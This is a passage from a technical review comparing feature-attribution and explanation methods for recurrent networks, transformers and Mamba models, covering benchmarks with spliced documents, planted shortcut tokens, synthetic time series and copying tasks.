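In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tested larger trained networks on real text. They trained classifiers on posts from 20 newsgroups and on positive and negative Yelp reviews. They then shuffled the sentences of the test documents, joined them ten at a time, and had the networks classify the results. If a network classifies a spliced document as electronics, the word that an explanation method scores highest should come from an electronics post.

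This avoids relying on human judges, who may not know what the network has learned. For example, a human annotator did not mark the surname "Kolstad" as relevant to electronics, but 11 of its 13 appearances in the newsgroup data are in electronics posts.

In a second test, networks read Wikipedia sentences up to the verb and predicted whether it would be singular or plural. When the prediction was right, the highest-scoring word should have been the subject. The table shows how often each method chose an acceptable word, in percent, for the GRU and then the LSTM:

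| Method | Spliced reviews | Spliced posts | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 69, 70 | 20, 22 | 27, 27 |
| Gradient, Euclidean norm | 61, 67 | 45, 25 | 48, 63 |
| Gradient times input | 88, 81 | 79, 59 | 81, 73 |
| Integrated gradients | 84, 85 | 81, 60 | 90, 78 |
| Blanking one word | 80, 74 | 78, 60 | 91, 86 |
| Relevance propagation | 92, 91 | 82, 79 | 90, 86 |
| DeepLIFT | 91, 94 | 82, 78 | 91, 85 |
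| LIMSSE | 94, 93 | 85, 83 | 62, 67 |

Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, in versions that assign no credit to gates, were the most consistent. LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on random extracts of one to six words. It did very well on spliced documents, where a short phrase can reveal the topic, but badly on subject-verb agreement, where the subject may be more than six words from the verb.

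Blanking seven neighbouring words at once instead of one raised the LSTM's result from 60 to 74 percent on spliced posts but lowered it from 86 to 63 percent on verbs. Blanking a longer passage can remove several clues to the same topic, but makes it harder to single out one noun.

For the LSTM on spliced posts, integrated gradients scored 60 percent, barely above the 59 percent for gradient times input. Poerner and colleagues had blamed saturation for that low score and expected averaging gradients along a path to help more. They suggest that the 50 points they used on the path may have been too few.

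The verb results overstate the methods' accuracy, because in 66 percent of the sentences the subject was the last word before the verb. The scores for wrong predictions are more informative. When the network chose the wrong verb form, a noun with the predicted grammatical number could have misled it. Relevance propagation gave such a noun the highest score in 58 percent of these cases for the GRU and 52 percent for the LSTM, compared with 12 or 13 percent for random words.

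The known answers in both tests have exceptions. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good sign of a plural verb. Poerner and colleagues argue that such exceptions affect the absolute percentages but not the comparison between methods. This is true only if the exceptions affect all methods equally. If the network used "few", a faithful method that highlights it loses a point to one that highlights nouns regardless of what the network used.

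### Planted shortcuts in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, checked that their networks used the planted words. They wanted to know which methods would help a developer discover that a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as a rating of "3 out of 10" in a review. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Copy some of the training texts, insert special tokens that occur nowhere else, and set each copy's label according to the tokens, ignoring what the text says.
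2. Train one network on the original texts plus these copies, and another on the original texts alone.
3. Test both on new texts with the tokens. The first network should be right almost every time and the second only half the time.
4. Check whether the explanation method ranks the tokens at the top.

They planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not reliably predict the label.

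The experiments used two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. On texts with shortcuts, the bidirectional LSTMs were right at least 99.8 percent of the time, and the versions of BERT, a transformer, at least 99.7 percent. Networks trained without the shortcuts scored 50 percent.

The table shows precision, the share of the one or two top-ranked tokens that had been planted, averaged over the three datasets. LIME used copies of each text with random words masked.

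| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Euclidean norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Gradient, mean of components | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, reference of 0 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Three methods always found a single token in the LSTM but often missed one of a pair. Gradient times input did worst on long film reviews with a token in context, where its precision was 0.35. A developer would have to go an average of 212 places down its ranking to find both tokens, compared with 161 in a random ranking. One of the two probably often had a negative score, which put it near the bottom.

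Bastings and colleagues used only one trained network for each configuration, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The contrast between LSTM and BERT is far too large to be explained by chance.

### Informative blocks in time series

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, compared ten methods on 70 synthetic datasets. Most of the series have 50 time steps with 50 features each. As in the group's earlier test for fading scores, these series are noise with 1 added to certain readings in one class and subtracted in the other. The altered readings form a block in some designs and are confined to a few features or a few time steps in others. The networks were a standard LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer.

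The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method. For the LSTM, masking the highest-scoring readings lowered accuracy no faster than masking random ones, whichever method scored them. Across networks, the methods whose rankings lowered accuracy fastest usually had the lowest precision and recall. A good result in a deletion test therefore did not mean a method had found the informative readings.

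However, a network doesn't need all the informative readings. In the larger blocks, more than 875 of the 2,500 readings are informative. With independent noise of standard deviation 1, a classifier that averaged three of them would be right 96 percent of the time. If a network used only a few readings, a faithful method could give the rest of the block a score of 0 and get very low recall. Precision is a fairer measure here, because the readings outside the block contain no information about the class.

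Ismail and colleagues found that the methods often identified the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every feature within them. They call this a conflation of time and feature. The convolutional network's heat map for a handwritten digit was clear when they presented the digit as 784 steps of one feature, but much worse when they presented it as 28 steps of 28 features.

They leave the exact cause open, but the chain rule suggests part of it. In a recurrent network, the gradient for any feature at step t includes the factor ∂y/∂h_t, which all the features at that step share. Gradients fade from step to step, so this factor can vary enormously over a long series. The weights that distinguish one feature from another are the same at every step, so a feature's position in time can easily affect its gradient more than those weights do.

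Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works with any explanation method:

1. Compute the ordinary map of scores for the series.
2. For each time step, set all its features to 0, recompute the whole map, and add up the absolute changes in the scores. The total is the step's time relevance.
3. At each step whose time relevance exceeds a threshold, do the same for one feature at a time, to get a feature relevance. At the other steps, set it to 0.
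4. Multiply the time relevance by the feature relevance.

Rescaling the convolutional network's gradients raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for a fixed block and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving one. For the other networks, Ismail and colleagues show example heat maps that became clearer. Rescaling takes much more computation, because a series of 50 steps and 50 features can require 2,550 maps instead of one.

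A version that uses less compute masks each feature over the whole series. It needs only 100 maps, but it can highlight inputs that don't matter. Suppose temperature matters only at step 1 and pressure only at step 2. Both steps and both features then have high relevance, so multiplying step relevance by feature relevance also highlights temperature at step 2 and pressure at step 1.

Both versions measure changes in the scores rather than in the output. In the recurrence h_t = 0.5 h_(t−1) + x_t, the gradients are the same whatever the input values are, so rescaling them would give every time step a relevance of 0. Rescaling gradient times input would give sensible time relevances of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for the inputs 4, 1, 1, 1. Rescaling can therefore miss a time step that the original method scored correctly.

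### Why do the rankings differ?

The next table ranks the methods within each experiment, where 1 is best and a dash means the researchers gave no comparable result. For subtraction, the ranking uses the share of the score that falls on the two relevant steps. The table omits the benchmark by Ismail and colleagues because they found no clear ranking.

| Method | Subtraction, LSTM | Spliced posts, LSTM | Verb agreement, LSTM | Shortcuts, LSTM | Shortcuts, BERT |
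|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 1 | 2 | 1= | – | – |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | – | 3= | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Blanking one step | 3 | 3= | 1= | – | – |
| LIME or LIMSSE | – | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient, Euclidean norm | – | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Relevance propagation ranks first or second in every experiment that included it, but Bastings and colleagues left it out of the experiment with the best check that the network used the planted inputs. In that experiment, integrated gradients rank first for the LSTM, narrowly ahead of LIME. For BERT, the ranking in the last column uses the reference input that gave integrated gradients their best result.

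Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A spliced document contains evidence for several topics. The gradient norm has no sign, so it can rank a word highly because the word is evidence against the predicted topic. A planted shortcut determines the label by itself, so there is less opposing evidence for the norm to rank highly.

The norm nevertheless worked much worse for the LSTM than for BERT on the same shortcuts. On two-token shortcuts, its precision for the LSTM was about 0.5, so it typically found one token and missed the other. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this. A recommendation based on BERT can therefore be wrong for an LSTM.

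The way a method combines a word's scores into one number can matter more than the choice of method. For BERT, taking the norm of the gradient gave a precision of 0.98, while averaging the gradient's components gave 0.42. Averaging lets positive and negative components cancel. For the LSTM on spliced posts, the gradient norm found an acceptable word 25 percent of the time, and multiplying the same gradients by the embeddings raised this to 59 percent.

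The reference input had a large effect on integrated gradients for BERT. Average precision was 0.66 with the embedding of a mask token as the reference, 0.44 with zeros and 0.36 with a padding token. The reference mattered less for the LSTM, where zeros gave 0.88 and an unknown-word token 0.84. Using 1,000 points on the path instead of 100 made little difference in either network. For the LSTM with one token in long film reviews, explaining the probability instead of the class score lowered precision from about 1 to between 0.75 and 0.78.

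### Does the network use the planted input?

A planted input is the right answer only if the network depends on it, and high accuracy alone doesn't prove that. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of X-ray images in which a watermark accompanies cancer. A network could ignore the watermark and still do well by using the medical signs. They also re-examined an earlier test in which the background of a picture revealed whether it showed a dog or a bird. A network trained on those pictures could recognise the animals without the background, so an attribution method that highlighted the animal was not necessarily wrong.

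To solve this, they weaken the original evidence by keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. They then add a watermark that matches the new label. Without the watermark, a two-class network's expected accuracy cannot exceed the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5, the original image contains no information about the new label, so accuracy well above 50 percent on a large test set must come from the watermark. Bastings and colleagues achieved much the same by setting labels without regard to the text.

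A network can also use the absence of a watermark. If one class has a mark at the top and the other a mark at the bottom, the network may check only the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore count scores at either place as correct. They trained image classifiers on randomly assigned labels, and none of the five methods they tested reliably put all its scores where the evidence was. The best, SHAP, put 69 percent of its scores in regions that covered 40 percent of the image on average.

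*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a software package that plants a pattern in background noise, records its location, and measures how well explanation scores match that location. It provides tools for comparing explanation methods but does not rank them. In a time series, information can leak out of the planted region during data preparation. Baer warns that the generated classes may differ in unintended ways that a network could use.

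The package's example may illustrate this problem. One class contains a pulse and the other an oscillation, each lasting 30 of 100 steps, and the data are then standardised. Suppose each series is standardised separately and the pulse averages 1 over its window. Subtracting the mean lowers the other 70 readings by 0.3. The oscillation averages 0, so its background doesn't move. The mean of 70 noisy readings varies by only about 0.12, so a network could often identify the class from the background alone. If it did, a faithful explanation would highlight the background, and the test would count that as wrong.

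A method that finds a planted input the network demonstrably uses may still miss the evidence the network uses in real data. Bastings and colleagues planted artificial tokens that fully determine the label, whereas the words in "3 out of 10" are ordinary and informative only together. In their results, a method that succeeded with one artificial token didn't always succeed with two. Developers can get closer to a real case by planting in their own data a shortcut like the one they suspect, then testing the methods on their own kind of network.

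Even when the informative region is known, an explanation's score can depend on how the test removes evidence. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains time-series classifiers by replacing whole regions, such as one wave of a heartbeat, with realistic generated ones. On synthetic series with known informative regions, the method's faithfulness score was 0.872 when the test used realistic generated replacements and −0.184 when the replacement didn't have to resemble real data. All of the classifiers were convolutional, so the size of this gap for an LSTM or GRU remains unknown.

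## Do the same problems arise in transformers and in newer recurrent models such as Mamba?

Transformers mix information between positions at every layer, so their attention weights are even harder to connect to the input words than those of an LSTM with one attention layer. Mamba has no attention layer. Researchers can calculate similar weights from its recurrence, but those weights have much the same faults.

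### Attention in every layer

A transformer layer gives each position a weighted average of vectors from other positions, and a skip connection adds the position's old vector to the result. Most layers have several heads, each of which computes its own average with separate weights. The next layer attends to the resulting vectors, so a weight in the tenth layer applies to a vector that nine earlier layers have already mixed.

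Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to trace attention weights back to the input. As Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) describe it in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, rollout averages the heads of each layer, adds 1 to every position's weight on itself to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the matrices of all the layers together.

Suppose a text has two words and the first attends only to itself. The second word gives the first a weight of 0.8 in layer 1 and 0.1 in layer 2, and gives itself the rest in each layer. In a heat map of layer 2, the first word seems hardly to matter. Rollout gives the first word a weight of (0.1 × 2 + 1.9 × 0.8) / 4, or 0.43.

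Rollout accounts for mixing but still ignores the vectors that the weights multiply. Kobayashi and colleagues, also in 2020, scored positions by the length of the weighted vector instead. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, write a later form of this idea as a sum with one vector per input position:

y_i = Σ_j T_i(x_j)

T_i(x_j) is the total vector that position j adds to position i in one layer, including the skip connection when i = j. The score is the length of this vector. A weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 0.1 gives a score of 0.07, while a weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 2 gives 0.6.

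A vector's length doesn't show whether the vector increases or reduces the output. If two positions add 4 and −1 along the same direction, the output is 3 and the length-based scores are 4 and 1, although the second position reduced the output. ALTI, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures how much closer each vector brings the sum to the final output and sets negative values to 0, so here it assigns the whole score to the first position.

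Ali and colleagues tested three scores on a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. One came from Chefer and colleagues (2021), who multiply relevance propagation scores by the gradients of the attention weights in each layer, then combine the layers as rollout does. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over masking levels from 10 to 90 percent of the pixels. A good ranking has a low value in the first column and a high value in the second.

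| Score | Highest-scoring pixels masked first | Lowest-scoring pixels masked first |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, averaged over layers | 20.7 | 40.8 |
| Rollout | 20.6 | 43.5 |
| Relevance times gradient | 15.4 | 48.1 |

Rollout was no better than plain attention at finding the most important pixels. Adding gradients and relevance helped much more, as multiplying attention by the gradient did in LSTMs.

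### A recurrence with coefficients that depend on the input

In a standard transformer every position attends to every other, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Gu and Dao designed a model whose computation grows only in proportion to the length, and presented it in *Mamba* (2023). Its core is a selective state-space model:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

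"Selective" means that the model computes A_t, B_t and C_t from the input at each step. These coefficients act roughly like an LSTM's forget, input and output gates. But an LSTM's gates also depend on the previous hidden state, and its memory passes through a tanh. Mamba's recurrence has neither feature, so it is linear once the coefficients are known, which allows training to process the whole sequence in parallel.

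At each step, the step size Δ_t controls both how much of the old state Mamba keeps and how much of the new input it adds. Mamba multiplies the old state by A_t = exp(Δ_t A), where A is a learned constant, and multiplies the new input by Δ_t. If A is −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90 percent of the old state and adds little of the new input. A step size of 2.3 keeps only 10 percent of the old state and adds 23 times as much of the new input as a step size of 0.1 does. The update gate of a GRU similarly keeps less of the old state when it adds more of the new input.

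In each Mamba block, a short convolution combines each position with the few before it. The result passes through the SiLU function, z · σ(z), and then through the recurrence. A gate then multiplies the output. The blocks are stacked like the layers of a transformer, and a model with 370 million parameters has 48 of them.

### The attention hidden in the recurrence

Substituting the recurrence into itself turns each output into a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

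y_t = Σ_(j≤t) C_t A_t A_(t−1) … A_(j+1) B_j x_j

The recurrence h_t = 0.5 h_(t−1) + x_t is a simple case with A = 0.5 and B = C = 1. Its weights for y_4 are 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on x_1 to x_4. Ali and colleagues put such weights into a matrix with one row per output and one column per input, and call it a hidden attention matrix. Mamba's weights change with the input, as attention weights do, whereas earlier state-space models have fixed coefficients and so apply the same weights to every sequence.

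Hidden attention weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. There are also far too many of them to read, because Mamba processes each component, or channel, of the input vectors with its own recurrence, and each channel has its own matrix of weights. One small image model has 384 channels per layer, while a transformer of similar size has 3 heads. The 370-million-parameter language model has 48 blocks of at least 1,024 channels each, so it produces more than 49,000 matrices for a single text.

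Ali and colleagues average the matrices over channels and then apply rollout. The average can hide strong effects because weights with opposite signs cancel. Their second method, Mamba-Attribution, multiplies the average by the gradients of the block's output for a chosen class, which makes the map specific to that class.

Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, objected that these matrices cover only the core of the block. They wrote the other operations as matrices too and multiplied them all together:

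H = G · α · S · M

M applies the convolution, S contains the σ(z) factors of the SiLU function, α is the hidden attention matrix, and G contains the values of the gate. Mamba-2, a later version, has an additional matrix for its normalisation step. Similar matrices have been derived for Griffin, RWKV, RetNet and HGRN, which also combine gates with a linear recurrence.

The larger matrices gave clearly better rankings. The next table repeats the masking test on a Mamba model for images:

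| Score | Highest first: core only | Highest first: whole block | Lowest first: core only | Lowest first: whole block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention, averaged over layers | 17.3 | 13.3 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| With gradients | 16.6 | 11.4 | 39.6 | 51.3 |

These figures don't show that Mamba is easier to explain than the transformer in the earlier table. The two networks may respond differently to blacked-out pixels, and Ali and colleagues warn against that conclusion.

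The gains were smaller on language tasks. Wolf and colleagues tested models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on a set of reasoning questions. Their matrices improved the results by about 2 percent when the researchers added the highest-scoring words first, and by 10 to 13 percent when they removed the lowest-scoring words first.

They also measured how well the maps covered the main object in a photograph. The overlap was 62.5 percent with the whole block, 55.8 percent without the gate, 50.6 percent without the convolution and 53.2 percent with the core alone. Leaving out only the convolution was therefore worse than leaving out the convolution, the gate and the activation together. This test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since a network may also rely on the background.

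### What the hidden weights leave out

A hidden attention weight has to be multiplied by its input before it says anything about a contribution, and even the product can mislead because the inputs also determine the weights. Ali and colleagues provide a good example in a proof about what Mamba can compute. The task is to count how many 1s in a row end at the current position. One channel can do this with A_t = x_t and B_t = C_t = 1:

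h_t = x_t h_(t−1) + x_t

The inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 give the counts 1, 2, 0, 1. The table shows how the last count depends on each input:

| Input | Hidden attention weight | Weight times input | Last count if this input is flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x_2 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x_3 = 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| x_4 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third input adds nothing to the sum, but flipping it raises the count from 1 to 4, a larger change than any other flip makes. This input sets A_3 to 0, which erases the contributions of the first two inputs, much as a forget gate can erase an LSTM's memory. No score that treats the coefficients as constants can capture this effect.

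Stacking the blocks adds the problem of context mixing, because the second block reads y_1 to y_4, each of which already combines several inputs. Rollout can trace the weights back through the blocks, but it ignores the vectors' sizes and directions in Mamba, as it does in a transformer.

### Relevance propagation for Mamba

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, started from gradient times input and looked for the operations at which the scores stop adding up to the output. They found three and changed the calculation at each:

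1. **The activation.** SiLU(2) is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18 because σ(z) also rises with z. MambaLRP holds σ(z) constant, which gives 1.76.
2. **The recurrence.** A_t, B_t and C_t all depend on the input, and their derivatives add further terms. MambaLRP holds all three constant.
3. **The gate.** Both factors of the product come from the block's input, so gradient times input counts the product twice. For x · x at x = 3, it gives 18 instead of 9. MambaLRP gives each factor half of the product.

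The second change applies the LSTM gate rule to Mamba. The third divides relevance equally between the two factors. Equal division had done badly in LSTMs, where it halves the relevance of old content at every time step. In Mamba it applies once per block, and both halves return to the block's input. However, the gate depends only on the current position, so the gate's half of the relevance stays at that position even when the evidence came from earlier ones. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried holding one factor constant, and found that dividing the relevance worked better.

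The changes make the scores add up to the output, but users don't always want that. When the counting channel reads 1, 1, 1, 1, it outputs 4. Holding the coefficients constant gives each input a score of 1. Gradient times input gives scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10, but each score is exactly how much the count falls when that input alone is set to 0.

In trained networks, though, MambaLRP did much better than gradient times input even in deletion tests. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced features in order of relevance, once from the top and once from the bottom, and measured the area between the two curves of the class score. A higher value is better, and a random ranking gives about 0. The text results are for a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters:

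| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Medical biographies | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.11 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gradient times input | −0.11 | −0.63 | −0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.38 | −2.30 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 1.07 | 1.22 |
| Hidden attention, rollout | 0.43 | 1.08 | 2.43 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.63 | 3.01 | 2.68 |
| Relevance propagation without the Mamba rules | 0.96 | 3.46 | 2.55 |
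| MambaLRP | 1.25 | 4.23 | 4.72 |

Gradient times input was no better than random on any of the three, although it did fairly well on LSTMs. The recurrence seems to be the main reason. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left out only the rule for the recurrence, the ImageNet result fell from 4.72 to 0.14, and the result on film reviews, with a smaller model, fell from 1.98 to 0.58. Leaving out either of the other two rules lowered the result by less than 15 percent.

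Ignoring the coefficients' dependence on the input improves results on a deletion test, even though deleting a word also changes the coefficients. One possible explanation is that words like the 0 in the counting example, which matter mainly by resetting the memory, are rare in these data. Another is that a gradient predicts the effect of such a large change badly, so leaving out the coefficients' contribution does less harm than including a poor estimate.

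The MambaLRP paper also describes a test in which a 2.8-billion-parameter model had to retrieve a passkey hidden among repeated filler sentences. It compares the words MambaLRP rated most relevant with the passkey's location, at three text lengths and eleven positions, and reports that MambaLRP identified the information the model used. The test is easy, but it is fair because the filler contains no passkey, so the right answer is known.

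### Following one word through a block

Pitorro and Treviso's method, LaTIM, extends the transformer sum y_i = Σ_j T_i(x_j) to Mamba. It computes the vector that each earlier position adds to a block's output, after the convolution, recurrence and gate. Each position's score can then be the vector's length or its ALTI value, as in a transformer.

The convolution and the activation make an exact division among words impossible. The convolution adds up several neighbouring words, and SiLU of a sum generally differs from the sum of the separate SiLUs. If two words contribute 2 and −2, the true result is SiLU(0) = 0, but applying SiLU to each word separately gives 1.76 and −0.24, which add up to 1.52. LaTIM uses these separate values because they produced smaller errors than the other approximations Pitorro and Treviso tried. The errors grew with depth, from 0.21 in the first third of the blocks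 to 0.57 in the last third.

They also retrained a model without this activation, which makes the division exact. Its translations scored 83.3 on a standard quality measure, against 83.4 for the original model. As with other redesigned networks, the exact attributions explain only the retrained model.

To test the method on a task with a known answer, they trained small models to copy a string of 50 tokens. The score for each copied token should be highest at the matching token in the original, or right beside it. The table gives the average precision, where 1 means that every correct position ranks above every wrong one:

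| Method | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | – |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.47 | 0.71 |

LaTIM performed best on both models, although no method did well on Mamba-1. Pitorro and Treviso took the heat maps from the layer where they had seen the copying occur. This choice helps a method that describes single layers, and a user who doesn't know which layer to look at wouldn't have that advantage.

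The choice of layer matters even more in their translation test. They compared each method's scores with reference alignments between German and English words, using an error rate (0 is perfect). For the larger Mamba-1 model, LaTIM's vector lengths had an error of 0.44 at the best layer, and hidden attention had 0.85. MambaLRP, which combines all the layers, had 0.47, while LaTIM's own all-layer version had 0.69. Finding the best layer requires the correct alignments, so MambaLRP may be the safer choice when those aren't available. A good alignment is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

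A retrieval test suggests how the maps could help explain errors. Pitorro and Treviso gave Mamba-2 models several keys, each paired with a number, and asked for the number paired with one of them. In one example, a 370-million-parameter model returned the wrong number, and LaTIM's heat map showed that the model had not focused consistently on the right key. This plausibly explains the mistake, but they didn't check the explanation by changing the input.

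### Video and images

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) explains VideoMamba, which classifies video clips. Its classifier reads the state only at the position where a backward scan through the clip ends. READ therefore needs only one row of the hidden attention matrix, which it collects during a single forward pass. With the coefficients held constant, this row divides the scan's final state exactly among the positions.

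The step from the state to the class score is approximate because READ treats the later blocks as if they passed each contribution on unchanged. READ also accounts for a final normalisation that removes the length of the vector. If the vector is (3, 4), adding another (3, 4) doubles its length but leaves the normalised vector at (0.6, 0.8), so the addition has no effect on the class score. A method that multiplied the addition by the classifier's weights could still give it a large score. READ avoids this by averaging the gradient of the normalised score along the path from the vector before each block to the vector after it.

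Further corrections change the map itself:

- READ spreads each score over the neighbouring positions that the convolution had combined.
- In each block, it keeps only the 96 channels with the largest weights.
- It shrinks a score when the blocks disagree about its sign. Contributions of +5 and −4 from two blocks add up to 1, but READ multiplies this by (1/9)², which leaves 0.01. Contributions of 0.5 and 0.5 also add up to 1 and stay unchanged.
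- For the scores of whole frames, it partly corrects for the advantage of frames from which more information can reach the final position.

The third correction makes the maps cleaner, but it isn't clear that it makes them more faithful. Both pairs of contributions add the same amount to the estimated class score.

Trędowicz and colleagues compared READ with integrated gradients, MambaLRP and another gradient method on three video datasets and three model sizes. They describe READ's faithfulness as competitive with that of the other methods, so the advantage they claim is mainly that it needs less computation.

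*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, assigns attribution to the coefficients instead of holding them constant. It adapts DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image classifier, and explains the difference between an image's class score and that of a reference image. When several factors of a product differ from their reference values, the method divides their joint effect equally among them. For example, the recurrence multiplies the step size, B_t and the input. If all three are 0 for the reference and 1, 2 and 3 for the image, the product rises from 0 to 6, and the method attributes 2 to each factor.

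In the counting example, a reference of 1, 1, 1, 1 gives a count of 4, and the actual inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 give 1. Only the third input differs from the reference, so a complete method of this kind gives it the whole change of −3. MambaLRP gives it 0. With a reference of zeros, the third input matches its reference, so the complete method also gives it 0. Kakati and Puhan average the results over four reference images of random noise.

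Kakati and Puhan report that MambaLIFT ranked pixels significantly better than MambaLRP in two sizes of VMamba when the test replaced pixels with the average colour, but not when it blurred them. MambaLIFT also divides the score among mechanisms, such as the memory and the writing of new inputs. These shares add up exactly to the score, but Kakati and Puhan found that they don't predict the effect of intervening on a mechanism.

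### Old tests on new models

LaTIM was tested only on language, READ on video and MambaLIFT on images, while hidden attention and MambaLRP were tested on both language and images. The main experiments in these papers don't use hospital records or sensor readings, so they offer little guidance for explaining a Mamba model of patient data.

The Mamba papers by Ali and colleagues and by Wolf and colleagues both evaluate hidden attention by masking inputs and comparing attention maps with objects. Both cite Jain and Wallace, but neither repeats their tests with shuffled and alternative attention weights.

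Shuffling would also be harder to interpret here. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that attention weights are not free parameters, and their objection applies even more strongly to hidden attention because the same coefficients appear in many weights. In a recurrence with one state component, the ratio between the weights of the first two inputs is A_2 B_1 / B_2 in every later output. For h_t = 0.5 h_(t−1) + x_t, the first input has half the weight of the second in y_3 and every later output. Shuffling a row would usually break this pattern and produce weights that no such recurrence could have. Mamba's channels add up several components, so the constraint is looser but still present.

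A fairer test would be to change the coefficients themselves, or to train a second Mamba model to make the same predictions with different hidden attention, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with LSTMs.
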